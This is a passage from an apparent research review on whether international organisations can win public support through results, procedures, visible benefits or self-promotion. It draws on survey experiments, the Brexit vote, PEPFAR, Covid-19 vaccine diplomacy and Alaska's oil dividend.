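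Strebel and colleagues also varied whether the commission needed local governments to approve its decisions. When it could act without their approval, people cared more about who its members were. Local governments here are roughly equivalent to member states in an international organisation, so of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a body no longer needs consent. People apparently wanted more control over the commission when other authorities could not stop it. An underground line is very different from a vaccine programme, and an election is much easier to organise for a city commission than for an international secretariat. Still, the finding suggests that an international organisation free of its member states' control would face stronger demands about its procedures, however well it performed.

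### How much can results compensate for?

The claim that good results can compensate for poor procedures is easier to defend than the claim that people are indifferent to procedures, and a conjoint experiment can roughly estimate the size of that compensation. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, surveyed just over 2,000 people in each of Germany and the United States in May 2019. Each respondent saw four pairs of invented organisations and rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9. The main analysis included only people who passed an attention check, 66 per cent of the Americans and 54 per cent of the Germans.

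| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Solves most important problems, not few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Benefits all countries equally, not some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Citizens have a say, not only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Decision-making is public, not confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Extensive power over member countries, not limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

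One hypothetical organisation solves most important problems but answers only to powerful countries, while another solves few but gives citizens a say. On the American figures, the first gains 0.29 for its results and the second gains 0.55 for its procedure, so the second is ahead. If the first also benefits all countries equally, its total gain rises to 0.61 and it moves narrowly ahead. If it then keeps its decision-making confidential while the second publishes everything, it falls behind by about 0.4. The order is the same on the German figures in all three cases.

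These sums are approximate because a feature's effect may depend on which other features it is combined with. Dellmuth and Tallberg also simulated whole organisations, and moving from the least to the most attractive design raised predicted confidence from 4.2 to 5.9 in Germany and from about 4.3 to about 6 in the United States. The separate effects add up to more than two points in each country, so the sums probably overstate the combined effect somewhat.

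The simulation also shows that much of people's confidence did not depend on how an organisation was described. The least attractive organisation, which solved few problems, favoured some countries, met in secret and let only the powerful decide, still scored above 4 out of 9.

On these figures, good results could make up for one serious fault in procedure, especially if the benefits were widely shared, but probably not for several at once. An organisation that had freed itself from its members' governments without giving citizens a say or publishing its decisions would have several such faults.

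### Approving of the policies without trusting the institution

Confidence ratings may combine two separate opinions, since someone may like what an institution is doing without trusting it to decide what to do next. In *Thinking Locally, Acting Globally*, Allen and Sahasrabuddhe (2025) measured these opinions separately for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, whose decisions affect economies around the world. They ran two survey experiments that gave Americans information about this global role.

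Some respondents received information about the bank's performance and others about its procedures. According to Dellmuth and Tallberg's summary, information about performance affected support for the bank's policies but not trust in the bank, while information about procedures affected trust but not support for the policies. The information that affected trust expressed concern about the bank's democratic accountability.

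This is close to Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support. If the vaccine programme followed the same pattern, news of its success would make people more willing to let it keep vaccinating, but no more willing to let it decide which country gets scarce doses. An organisation that wanted to act against governments would need people's trust much more than their approval of its policies.

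This pattern may not carry over to international organisations. Congress created the Federal Reserve and can change it, so Americans who worry about its accountability have an obvious remedy. They have also lived with it for a long time and may have settled views about whether to trust it. International organisations have less established reputations, so new information about their performance could affect trust more.

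American opinion about the central bank also depends on who would otherwise control it. *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence* reports that support for the bank's independence rose when people learned that losing it would give the President more influence. Support was lower among people who expected someone from their own party to lead the executive. An international organisation might similarly gain support from people who distrust their national government, but it could lose that support at the next election. It also answers to many governments, which are unlikely to all be unpopular in the same year.

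### Does more authority cost an organisation support?

An organisation that overrode its members would need more authority to make binding decisions than most have now. Many scholars expect greater authority to make organisations less popular unless their procedures and performance also improve, but the best evidence on this conflicts.

In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017; final version 2019) found no loss of public support, on average, when countries pooled authority. In February 2016, they ran an experiment with 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" that would decide how much each country had to cut its emissions. The versions differed in whether every country or only a majority had to agree, and in whether the national legislature had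 to approve the outcome or it took effect automatically. Respondents then said whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions.

On average, people saw the conference as no less legitimate when it made decisions by majority and they took effect automatically than when decisions required unanimity and national approval. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since most people answered questions about the rules correctly, and those who read the majority version were more likely to say that it left their own country with no control. In both countries, people who thought their government would have no control also tended to see the conference as less legitimate, but changing the rules shifted too few people's views to alter the average.

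The estimates are too imprecise to show that authority does not reduce support. For the share who agreed that the conference was important, the 95 per cent confidence intervals included differences of up to 15 percentage points in Germany and 13 in the United States. Among Americans who were extremely interested in international politics, the stronger version raised agreement that the conference should continue to make decisions. It did not raise agreement on the other question, or among equally interested Germans, so this result may well be due to chance.

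By contrast, the conjoint experiment by Dellmuth and Tallberg found that "extensive" power over member countries lowered confidence by about a fifth of a point in both countries compared with "limited" power. "Some" power made no difference. The wording may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. "Extensive power over member countries" sounds alarming, whereas majority voting is an ordinary rule that people know from elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues also studied only climate change, on which many people had firm opinions before they read about any rules.

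How people respond to an organisation's authority may also depend on their outlook. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite work by Schlipphak and colleagues in which authority made organisations more legitimate to people with an international outlook and less legitimate to those with a national one. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's own American results, however, authority reduced support most among people who were neutral about international cooperation. It had no effect on those who opposed cooperation, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. In Germany, outlook made no clear difference.

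Support for international power again seems to depend on who controls it and what it is for. In a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, support for a world government rose significantly when it was described as democratic or as limited to global issues such as climate change. Large majorities favoured a world government described in these ways, though people may support one more readily because they never expect to see it.

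An organisation's purpose can itself reduce support. In Germany, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that an organisation promoting public health attracted 0.27 points less confidence than one ensuring peace and security, other things being equal. The difference in the United States was not significant. Nobody has explained the German result, which dates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, but it counts against the idea that health work is bound to be popular. If the effects simply add up, a health organisation with extensive power that solved most important problems would gain 0.39 points for its results but lose 0.18 for its power and 0.27 for its purpose. Germans would then have slightly less confidence in it than in a security organisation with limited power that solved few problems.

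### Do people credit the right organisation?

All these experiments link the results to the organisation for respondents. Outside a survey, people have to notice that measles has declined, find out that the vaccine programme was responsible, and remember this when someone asks about the programme. Dellmuth and colleagues note that people have usually heard of the main international organisations but know little about how they make decisions or perform.

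Even when people credit international organisations for results, they may credit the wrong one, since Koru and Mutz found that Americans rarely tell one international organisation from another. Their panel tracked opinions of four organisations between 2017 and 2024. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that overall support did not decline, but that Republicans and Democrats moved further apart.

Party loyalty and general attitudes to international cooperation seem to explain these opinions better than any one organisation's results. If so, a scandal at a different organisation could reduce support for the vaccine programme. Americans may be unusual, since their politics is more polarised than that of many countries. The study's findings might differ in a country where the programme runs most of the clinics.

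This is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which people reacted differently to the IMF, the Security Council and the climate body. People who rarely distinguish between organisations may still respond when a researcher tells them a fact about one. The experiments therefore measure how much results could add to an organisation's support if people knew about them, which is probably more than they add in practice.

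### Where the studies agree and conflict

In these studies, wherever researchers tested results and procedures together, both mattered for at least some organisations or some kinds of opinion. None of the studies supports the view that people care only about results. Two of them, on air pollution and on the underground line, tested whether good performance makes people stop caring about procedure and found little sign that it does.

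The studies disagree about whether performance or procedure matters more. Performance had the largest effect in the city-regions, procedure was ahead in the conjoint experiment on international organisations, and the two were about level in the four-country survey. Some of this disagreement comes from the options researchers offered. The difference between overspending by 5 per cent and by 25 per cent is moderate, and performance would presumably have looked even more important if a commission had spent three times its budget. "Only the powerful countries have a say" is close to the worst procedure anyone could describe, whereas an organisation that solves few important problems still solves some. Because the size of an effect depends on the alternatives, no single experiment can establish a general ranking.

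The findings on trust are harder to reconcile. Effective problem-solving raised average confidence in the four-country survey, but news of good performance did not raise trust in the Federal Reserve. "Confidence" may be a looser word that includes satisfaction with recent work. Familiarity may also matter. In the four-country survey, problem-solving significantly raised confidence only in the IMF, which people knew less well than the United Nations, and Americans presumably know their own central bank better than either. If news of good results mainly helps organisations that people know little about, its effect would shrink as an organisation became famous, which it must do to build a mass following.

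## Do visible benefits win lasting loyalty?

People who have benefited from an organisation may feel more strongly about it than people who have read one sentence about its record in a survey. A mother whose son survived a measles outbreak because he was vaccinated has a personal reason to defend the vaccine programme. If the programme reached enough families, a government that attacked it might face opposition from millions of voters like her.

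Five things have to happen before a vaccination programme can win loyalty for the international organisation behind it. The vaccine has to reach the village. The family has to notice the benefit, which is harder with vaccines than with most things because a child protected from measles looks the same as one who would never have caught it. They have to credit the programme rather than the nurse, the health ministry or the president. They have to care about the benefit enough for it to compete with concerns such as taxes or immigration. They then have to act, for example by voting. If 60 per cent of the people at each stage went on to the next, fewer than 8 per cent would complete all five.

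### How a programme creates its own defenders

The American political scientist Paul Pierson described how benefits can turn into political support in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). He argued that policies, which scholars usually treated as the results of politics, also change later politics, a process known as policy feedback. A programme gives people resources and a reason to organise to keep them. Through the programme, they also learn about what the government does and what they can expect from it.

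Social Security, the American public pension, is the usual example of a visible benefit that wins lasting loyalty. It gives tens of millions of older people a monthly income to protect, and they vote in large numbers. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their contributions into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the plan.

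The vaccine programme could build a constituency in the same way. Its keenest defenders might be nurses rather than patients, because a nurse whose whole salary comes from the programme would lose more from its closure than any one family would, and nurses are easier to organise than parents.

Suzanne Mettler, another American political scientist, found a serious weakness in this process. In a 2008 survey, she asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme, and then asked about particular programmes by name. *The Submerged State* (2011) reports that 60 per cent of those who had claimed the mortgage interest tax deduction said they had never used a government programme, as did 44 per cent of those who received Social Security pensions and 25 per cent of those who had used food stamps. Mettler argued that people overlook benefits that reach them through the tax system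 or a private company because they deal with a bank or an employer, not the state. Even a monthly payment from the government may go unrecognised, as with Social Security, perhaps because many pensioners think of it as their own money coming back.

International organisations usually work through intermediaries. A family may get its vaccine from a government nurse, in a clinic run by a charity, out of a box with the manufacturer's name on it. The family may not realise that an international organisation helped, much as homeowners who claim the mortgage deduction may not see it as a government benefit.

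Pierson's theory concerns national politics, where beneficiaries can vote for the politicians who control their benefits, as American pensioners do when they elect Congress. But the families in an international vaccine programme live under several dozen governments, and those who gain the most probably live in countries that contribute the least to its budget. They cannot vote out a finance minister in a donor country, however grateful they are for the programme.

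### EU money and the Brexit vote

On 23 June 2016, British voters decided whether to stay in the EU, which had spent heavily in some parts of the country and hardly at all in others. The money came from Cohesion Policy, the EU's regional aid programme, which pays for projects such as roads, training and support for small businesses. Between 2007 and 2013, it provided €1.20 per person in Surrey and Sussex and about €550 in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The referendum was therefore an unusually direct test of whether people reward an international body for spending money on them.

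The EU gives most of this aid to poor regions, where people had other reasons to vote Leave. Simply comparing aid with votes could therefore make the aid look useless even if it had won over many people.

Becker, Fetzer and Novy (2017), in *Who voted for Brexit?*, looked for the characteristics that best predicted the referendum result across 380 local areas. Education, income, unemployment and a history of manufacturing predicted the Leave vote well, but contact with the EU through immigration and trade predicted rather little of it. EU regional funds had no significant effect, according to a later summary of the results. Becker and colleagues warned that their method could not establish causes.

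Fidrmuc, Hulényi and Tunalı (2019), in *Can Money Buy EU Love?*, focused on the regional funds and first compared 37 large regions. Taken alone, EU money had almost no relationship with the Remain vote, while income per person accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. After they controlled for income or wages, employment and immigration, the estimated effect of the money was positive, but it was significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of four models. It was never significant once they also controlled for the stronger Leave vote in England and Wales.

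The relationship was clearer across 129 smaller regions, which correspond more closely to the places where the EU spent the money. With income and employment held constant, the Remain share rose by 0.016 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of EU money per person. Doubling the money was therefore associated with a Remain share about 1.1 percentage points higher (0.016 × ln 2 ≈ 0.011), and a tenfold increase, from €50 to €500, with a share about 3.7 points higher. The larger difference is not trivial, since Remain fell only 1.9 points short of half the vote, but it corresponds to a very large increase in spending.

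The regions that received more EU money, and so had more to lose from leaving, also had lower turnout, even after allowing for income and employment. Fidrmuc and colleagues calculated that nearly 2 million more people would have voted without this relationship. Leave won by just under 1.3 million votes. Remain would have needed about 82 per cent of the extra votes to win, not the two thirds that they estimated, because every extra Leave vote would have cancelled out a Remain vote. They did not think that EU money kept people at home. Poor regions may have weaker civic life, which would reduce turnout and which income figures do not fully capture.

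*It's not about the money* (Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua, 2020) uses a boundary in Wales to separate the effect of EU funding on the Brexit vote from the effect of poverty. The boundary, drawn in 1998, divided Wales into two regions that mattered only for EU funding. From 2000, West Wales and the Valleys received about €2 billion in each seven-year budget, while East Wales received about €300 million. People living close to the boundary had similar levels of education and employment on both sides, so a sudden change in the vote there would be good evidence that the money had affected it.

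Crescenzi and colleagues found no such change. In the 422 electoral wards within 10 kilometres of the boundary, the Remain vote was an estimated 0.7 percentage points lower on the side that received more money, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. They could have missed a real effect of about two points. They would also have missed any benefit that crossed the boundary. For example, one of the largest projects widened a main road on the western side, which drivers from the eastern side can also use.

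EU money did seem to help Remain in places where the job market had improved. On the western side, each percentage-point fall in unemployment between 2001 and 2011 was associated with about 1.8 more points for Remain, compared with 0.5 on the eastern side. This result is weaker than the first, because most versions of it were significant only at the 10 per cent level and the wards that gained jobs may have differed in other ways. If it is right, voters responded to improvements in their own lives, and spending that did not lead to them did not increase support for Remain.

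Many voters may not have known about the EU money. In 2015, only 9 per cent of people in the UK had heard of any EU project in their area, the lowest figure in the EU, where the average was 34 per cent. Fidrmuc and colleagues point out that many of the British projects, such as faster broadband and cleaner surroundings, were less noticeable than a new bridge. The Leave campaign publicised the cost, claiming that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, when the net figure was closer to £120 million. Neither side said much about regional aid. Becker and colleagues also suggest that people who did know about the money may have seen it as a handout and a sign of dependence on foreigners.

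Britain may therefore be an unusually hard case. In *Exchanging Money for Love?*, Bayerlein and Diermeier (2022) write that regional funding seems to have restrained Euroscepticism in the past, but they doubt whether it still did after the EU expanded into eastern Europe. Funding might win more goodwill in a country where a third of people can name a local project. But Cornwall and West Wales had received the highest level of EU support for about sixteen years when both voted to leave in the referendum.

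### Does medical help improve opinion of the country that gives it?

Medical aid that saves someone's life should leave a stronger impression on them than better broadband. Most research on medical aid concerns aid from one country to another, so it is only a rough guide to how people would respond to aid from an international organisation.

The most encouraging findings concern PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which the United States set up in 2003 to fight HIV in poorer countries. *Doing well by doing good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) compared PEPFAR funding with answers to a Gallup poll that asked whether people approved of the US leadership's performance. The study used answers from 2007 to 2010 and allowed for the change of president from Bush to Obama, according to the American broadcaster PRI (2016).

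The United States might have given more aid to countries where it was already popular. To account for this, Goldsmith and colleagues used the severity of each country's HIV problem as an instrumental variable. They estimated how much of the variation in aid was due to the disease, then tested whether that part was associated with higher approval. They concluded that approval of the United States in several African countries would have been substantially lower without PEPFAR.

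This method works only if HIV affected opinion of the United States solely through American aid. It is hard to be sure of this because the worst-affected countries are concentrated in southern and eastern Africa and have much else in common. Still, the method provides much better evidence than simply comparing aid and approval.

Goldsmith and colleagues attributed the effect to four features of PEPFAR, which was "targeted, sustained, effective, and visible". The US government took care to label what it paid for. Because the programme had all four features, the study cannot show which of them mattered or whether three would have been enough. Unlike a vaccine, HIV treatment is also ongoing, so it regularly reminds patients of the programme.

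The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Building prosperity, stability and security through strategic health diplomacy* reports that PEPFAR's effect on opinion lasted through 2016. Because the programme was still being funded then, this is evidence that goodwill lasts while people are receiving a benefit, but not that it would survive the end of the programme.

Goodwill abroad also gave PEPFAR little protection at home. Patients in Kenya or Zambia may have approved of the United States, but they could not vote in its elections. In 2025, the US government froze most foreign aid and then closed USAID, the agency that had delivered much of it.

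### Who got the credit for Covid-19 vaccines?

Covid-19 vaccines were about as visible as a medical benefit can be. Almost everyone knew about the disease, many people were anxiously waiting for a dose, and the news reported where the doses came from.

*Vaccine Diplomacy* (2023) reports surveys of the same people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru before and after mass vaccination began in early 2021. In the second round, 741 of the 1,068 vaccinated respondents named the country they thought had developed their vaccine. The share who trusted that country's government rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the share among people who thought their vaccine came from elsewhere.

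The second round also included an experiment in which half the respondents learned how many doses their country had received from each foreign supplier. Learning that a supplier ranked first rather than last raised the share who trusted its government by 12 points. The effects were largest for China, even though it had sold rather than donated nearly all its doses in the region. People who saw these figures became more likely to think the supplier wanted to stop the disease from spreading, which may explain why they trusted it more.

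These effects are sizeable, but the survey was online and covered only people who had at first been hesitant about vaccination. They also answered it within months of their first dose, when gratitude was probably strongest.

Donated vaccines seemed even more likely to win goodwill in South Korea. In June 2021, when most younger Koreans expected to wait months for a vaccine, the United States donated more than a million doses. The doses went mainly to men in their thirties and forties with military or civil defence duties, who filled all the appointments within 18 hours. No major party had questioned the vaccines, and the donation received heavy news coverage.

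Bae and Lee (2022), in *The Effect of Vaccine Provision on Foreign Policy Public Opinion*, surveyed 3,459 Koreans in the summer of 2021 and 2,006 of them again in January 2022. Those who received American vaccines did not come to think better of the United States, whether the doses were donated or bought by the Korean government. They did become more willing for South Korea to give vaccines to other countries, especially if their own dose had been donated. They seem to have felt some obligation to other people in need rather than to the donor.

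The two studies differ in many ways, so any explanation for their conflicting results is tentative. Perhaps Koreans had already made up their minds about the United States, their ally for seventy years, while many Latin Americans had weaker views about China. This would fit the earlier findings that news of good performance raised confidence in the IMF but not trust in the Federal Reserve.

In both studies, people were judging a foreign country. South Korea also received AstraZeneca doses through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. These doses carried a company's name and were given at Korean clinics as part of a Korean government programme. Few recipients would have looked into where their dose came from, so few would have felt grateful to COVAX.

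### What a label on a clinic can do

Donors try to solve this problem by putting their names on what they fund. *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters, 2015) tests how well this works in Bangladesh, where the United States had helped to fund the Smiling Sun network of health clinics for the poor since 1997. The survey began in September 2014 and covered 2,294 people across the country. Everyone watched a one-minute film about the clinics. Half saw a version with the clinics' own logo, and the other half saw one with the USAID logo and the words "From the American People" in Bangla.

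Immediately after the film, the interviewers asked where the clinics got most of their money. The American label raised the share who named the United States from 11 to 24 per cent, but 69 per cent still said they did not know, although the answer had been on screen throughout. Near the end of the interview, only 5 per cent of those who had seen the USAID logo mentioned USAID when asked what the logo was.

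The figures for people who had used the clinics cast more doubt on the idea that benefits create loyalty. Among those who saw the film without the American label, only 26 per cent of previous users knew that the United States was the main funder, although it had been paying for seventeen years. Previous users made up about 16 per cent of this group, so only about 4 per cent of the group had used a clinic and knew who paid for it. A loyal following would have to come from these people.

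The interviewers then told everyone in the second group that the United States had funded the clinics, and compared their opinions with those of the first group. On a scale from −1 (a bad influence on Bangladesh) to 1 (a good one), the average view of the United States rose from 0.80 to 0.84. There was little room for a larger rise because most people already had a good opinion. But the information did not significantly increase support for trade with the United States, and only 2 or 3 per cent in either group wanted American officers to command Bangladeshi peacekeepers. In the version published in 2017, Dietrich and colleagues concluded that such information can improve general attitudes but that donors' usual ways of providing it may not be enough.

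Showing people a label in a one-minute film is a weak test of its effect, since they might otherwise see it every week for years. But most of the clinics' own patients, who had been seeing the label in real life, still did not know who paid.

### Credit for local leaders

Dietrich and colleagues found that the information about American money also raised confidence in local government in Bangladesh, but did not change confidence in the national government. Some critics of aid expect people instead to lose respect for a government that leaves foreigners to provide its health care. Confidence in local government rose by 0.26 on a three-point scale among people who had used the clinics, while opinion of the United States rose by only 0.03, also on a three-point scale, among people who had at least heard of them. Users may have assumed that their local leaders had worked to attract the money.

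*Aiding the virtuous circle?*, by Winters, Dietrich and Mahmud, interprets foreign aid as a signal that a government is competent. The effect was largest among people who thought corruption was widespread, and who perhaps expected less of their leaders. For *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy* (2015), Dietrich and Winters told people in India that foreigners had paid for an HIV programme, and found no effect in either direction. Local authorities therefore do not always get credit for foreign aid, but there is little sign that it damages them.

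People can change their minds about who deserves credit for a benefit when they learn how it was provided. Guiteras and Mobarak (2014), in *Does development aid undermine political accountability?*, studied subsidies for building toilets in about a hundred Bangladeshi villages. According to a summary by IPA, a research organisation that helped to run the project, villagers credited their local leaders when they did not know where the money came from, but stopped once they learned who had paid. This result probably differs from that of the clinics because the villagers also learned that their leaders had done nothing to obtain the money.

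Officials have good reasons not to tell that story. Dietrich and colleagues describe research by Cruz and Schneider in which local politicians in the Philippines won votes from a project that the World Bank had funded and the national government had carried out. The vaccine programme could expect something similar, since the World Bank is also an international organisation. A mayor who opens the new clinic and appears in the local paper is likely to get more credit than an office in Geneva.

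Letting local politicians take the credit has advantages for an organisation that depends on consent. A mayor who wins votes from a clinic will want to keep it open and will lobby the health ministry on its behalf. But if the national government falls out with the organisation, parents who thank the mayor for the clinic have no particular reason to take the organisation's side, and the mayor may find it safer to take the government's. An organisation that insisted on the credit would have a better claim on the parents' loyalty, but politicians would have less reason to let it in.

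News coverage could help people credit the right organisation. Parizek (2025), in *Less in the West*, links the media attention that international organisations receive to how tangible they are in different parts of the world, with less attention in the West. This makes sense, since an organisation that runs clinics in Malawi may do nothing that a Belgian would see. This pattern is awkward for organisations funded mostly by Western governments, because voters there see the costs but have little direct experience of the benefits.

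Governments can also influence how people see an organisation by publicly blaming or defending it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues find that member states defend the IMF more often than they blame it, which suggests that an organisation has some protection in bad times. But governments need not share the credit when things go well. A finance minister can defend an IMF loan and still present the recovery as entirely the government's own work.

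### Alaska's oil dividend

Almost none of these difficulties apply to Alaska's oil dividend. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a public fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal share of the earnings, usually once a year. People apply for the money by name, and they know roughly when it will come and that it comes from the state's oil wealth. The dividend should therefore be among the benefits most likely to create a constituency that defends them.

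Alaska's oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend, and for a long time this won their loyalty. In 1999, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, its leaders asked voters whether the government could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. About 83 per cent said no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians treated the dividend as untouchable for years afterwards.

Then oil prices collapsed again, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. Opponents sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needed approval in the state budget each year like any other spending. An old law still set a formula for the payment, but the legislature and the governor did not have to follow it.

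Voters did react. Walker was trailing badly when he abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and make up the missing payments. Dunleavy needed the legislature's agreement and could not get it. In 2019, he tried to make room in the budget for the dividend with deep cuts to the state university and other services, which set off a campaign to remove him from office. Many Alaskans wanted a large dividend, but many also wanted a university and opposed an income tax.

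The state paid less than the old formula required in every year from 2016 to 2025. High oil prices pushed the payment above $3,000 in 2022, but in 2025 it was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have produced. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which was worth far more after adjusting for inflation.

Hundreds of thousands of people knew exactly what they were losing and could vote against those responsible. They stopped the dividend from being abolished but could not prevent cuts to it. They also faced a government that needed the money. An international organisation would have to rely on people who know much less about what it gives them, in countries where national politicians control the budget.

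Alaskans' loyalty was also narrow. They campaigned for their payment, but no popular movement tried to give the state corporation that manages the fund power over the rest of government. Similarly, a parent might march to keep a vaccine clinic open but still object if the organisation behind it tried to overrule the health ministry on anything else.

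## Can an organisation win people over by addressing them directly?

If parents thank the mayor for a clinic that an international organisation paid for, the organisation can tell them who paid. It can buy advertisements, put its leader on television or publish a report on the lives it has saved. Scholars call this self-legitimation, meaning an organisation's efforts to convince people that its authority is rightful. An organisation in dispute with a government particularly needs these efforts to work, because that government is unlikely to publicise the organisation's successes.

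### From the League of Nations to communication departments

The hope of reaching citizens directly is about a century old. The American president Woodrow Wilson said when he presented the plan for the League of Nations in 1919 that it would rely chiefly on "the moral force of the public opinion of the world". *Popular internationalism and international organization* (2025) examines efforts between the wars to give public opinion more power, and their limits. In Britain, the League's supporters organised the Peace Ballot, an unofficial vote in 1934 and 1935 in which more than 11 million people took part and large majorities backed the League. Italy invaded Ethiopia a few months later. When the British foreign secretary agreed to a plan that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia, a public outcry forced him to resign. But the League's members never cut off Italy's oil, and Italy completed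 its conquest in May 1936.

Ecker-Ehrhardt (2018), in *Self-legitimation in the face of politicization*, studied how 48 international organisations communicated with the public from 1950 to 2015. Over the decades, they wrote more formal rules for public communication and gave the work to specialised departments. Both changes went further as campaign groups organised across borders and gained access to decision-making. Protests and public scandals also help to explain why some organisations centralised more than others, so the departments grew partly as a defence against critics.

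In a later article, Ecker-Ehrhardt examined what leading officials of the United Nations, the IMF, WHO and the WTO shared on Twitter. The organisations mostly used it to broadcast to the public, although they claimed to be talking with people as equals. Leaders also direct some of their claims at their own staff, who need to believe in the organisation too, as von Billerbeck (2022) argues in *Talk from the Top*.

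In *Agents, audiences and peers*, Lenz and Schmidtke (2023) studied what organisations claim about themselves by coding 32,675 paragraphs from annual reports and summit statements that 28 regional organisations published between 1980 and 2019. They left out claims about what a particular member gains because they were interested in appeals for the lasting goodwill that Easton described. Organisations have long claimed mainly to solve problems. The EU, for instance, has called its single market "one of the great achievements of the Union" and credited it with jobs and growth. Some now make a wider range of claims. APEC, a forum for economic cooperation around the Pacific, also invokes democracy, security and national sovereignty.

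An organisation that promises to respect national sovereignty is badly placed to bypass governments and appeal directly to their citizens. It may have little choice about making that promise, since representatives of the member states usually help to draft the documents in which it praises itself, and so have some control over the wording.

### Whose praise do people believe?

In *Communication by Global Elites*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) tested whether praise and criticism change people's confidence in international organisations. In January 2015, they surveyed almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone answered questions about the United Nations, the IMF and the WTO. Europeans also answered a question about the EU, and Americans answered one about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

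Most participants read one sentence before rating their confidence in an organisation from 0 to 10, while a control group read nothing. In the sentence, civil society groups, the reader's own government or the organisation itself praised or criticised either how democratic the organisation was or how well it solved problems. In one version, the organisation "prides itself" on doing a very good job, and in another it "admits" to doing a very bad one.

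Praise from civil society groups raised confidence by an average of 0.36 points, and praise from governments had about the same effect. Praise from the organisations themselves had no significant effect. It also made no difference whether a message praised an organisation's results or how democratic it was. The table lists the organisations for which each kind of message had a significant effect.

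| Who speaks | Praise raised confidence in | Criticism lowered confidence in |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society groups | United Nations, IMF, WTO | United Nations, NAFTA |
| National governments | United Nations, WTO | WTO, EU |
| The organisation itself | None | United Nations, EU, IMF, WTO |

Some of the gaps may be due to small samples, especially for NAFTA, where only about 800 people gave usable answers. But self-praise failed for all five organisations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

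Dellmuth and Tallberg attribute this to credibility. People discount a speaker who gains from being believed, as the IMF does when it praises itself. This also explains why admissions of failure did damage, since an organisation has no obvious reason to invent them. Organisations can still persuade people about other subjects. Dellmuth and Tallberg's later review cites research in which criticism from the United Nations reduced Americans' support for drone strikes.

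The explanation does not fit all the evidence. In survey data from 52 countries, people had more confidence in environmental and women's groups than in governments, so Dellmuth and Tallberg expected civil society groups to be the most persuasive, but they were no more persuasive than governments. The wording may also have exaggerated the contrast, because "prides itself" sounds vain and "admits" implies that the failure is real. An organisation that quoted an outside auditor might do better, though mentioning independent evaluation did not bring the UNICEF advertisements more clicks.

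The review offers two other possible reasons why self-praise has little effect. Organisations may still be learning to defend themselves on polarised social media, and negative news coverage may drown out their messages. Neither can explain the result of an experiment that showed people the message directly, but outside a survey both would make it even harder for an organisation to win people over.

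### Is criticism stronger than praise?

On average, criticism lowered confidence by 0.28 points and praise raised it by 0.24. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that opponents of international organisations have an easier task than defenders. Psychologists have often found that people react more strongly to bad news than to good, and the later review reports the same pattern in other studies of international organisations.

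This experiment is fairly weak evidence that criticism affects confidence more than praise does, however. The gap is only 0.04 points, and it seems to come from the organisations' own messages, in which self-praise did not raise confidence and admitting faults lowered it. Praise had the larger effect when governments or civil society groups were speaking, so an organisation with respected supporters may be less vulnerable to criticism than the averages suggest. In Germany, though, no speaker's praise raised confidence, while criticism from all three kinds of speaker lowered it.

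Criticism from a government significantly lowered confidence only among people who supported a party in that government. If a health minister attacked the vaccine programme, it might keep most of its approval among opposition voters but lose it among the minister's own. The programme's overall rating might fall only slightly, but the government could defy the programme at less political risk, because the voters it might have lost over the issue would be the ones who had turned against the programme.

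Dellmuth and Tallberg describe survey experiments in Brazil, Germany and the United States in which people also changed their views of an organisation after learning what other citizens thought of it. The effect tended to be stronger when those citizens' opinions were negative and united. This suggests that an organisation would lose more from being known as unpopular than it might gain from being known as popular.

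### Can an organisation defend itself?

An organisation that cannot raise its support by praising itself may still be able to protect the support it has. *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (Ghassim, 2024) reports survey experiments from 2021 on the United Nations, the World Bank and WHO, with more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including Colombia, Egypt, France, Indonesia and Kenya. The experiments tested two kinds of attack, criticism by governments and protests by citizens, and two kinds of response, public statements and institutional reforms.

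The attacks did some damage, depending on the organisation. The responses did not raise support by themselves, which agrees with the earlier experiment, but they generally cancelled out the effect of an attack. Dellmuth and Tallberg had not tested whether a response could offset an attack, because their respondents read only one message about each organisation.

This is encouraging for an organisation that already has a following, but only if people hear its reply. Suppose a minister's attack lowers approval of the vaccine programme by 8 points among those who hear it, and the programme's answer restores all 8 among those who hear both. If everyone hears the minister but only a quarter hear the answer, approval still falls by 6 points. These numbers are invented, but Kenya's campaign against the ICC showed that such an imbalance is realistic.

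Other research that Dellmuth and Tallberg review suggests that opposing messages partly offset each other. Americans who read arguments both for and against the ICC formed more moderate opinions than those who read only one side. When international organisations accuse a government of violating human rights, they have less effect on people whose news prominently features the organisations' opponents.

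### Do reforms persuade better than statements?

In Ghassim's experiments, neither reforms nor statements raised support by themselves, even though a reform takes more effort than a press release and people might therefore take it more seriously.

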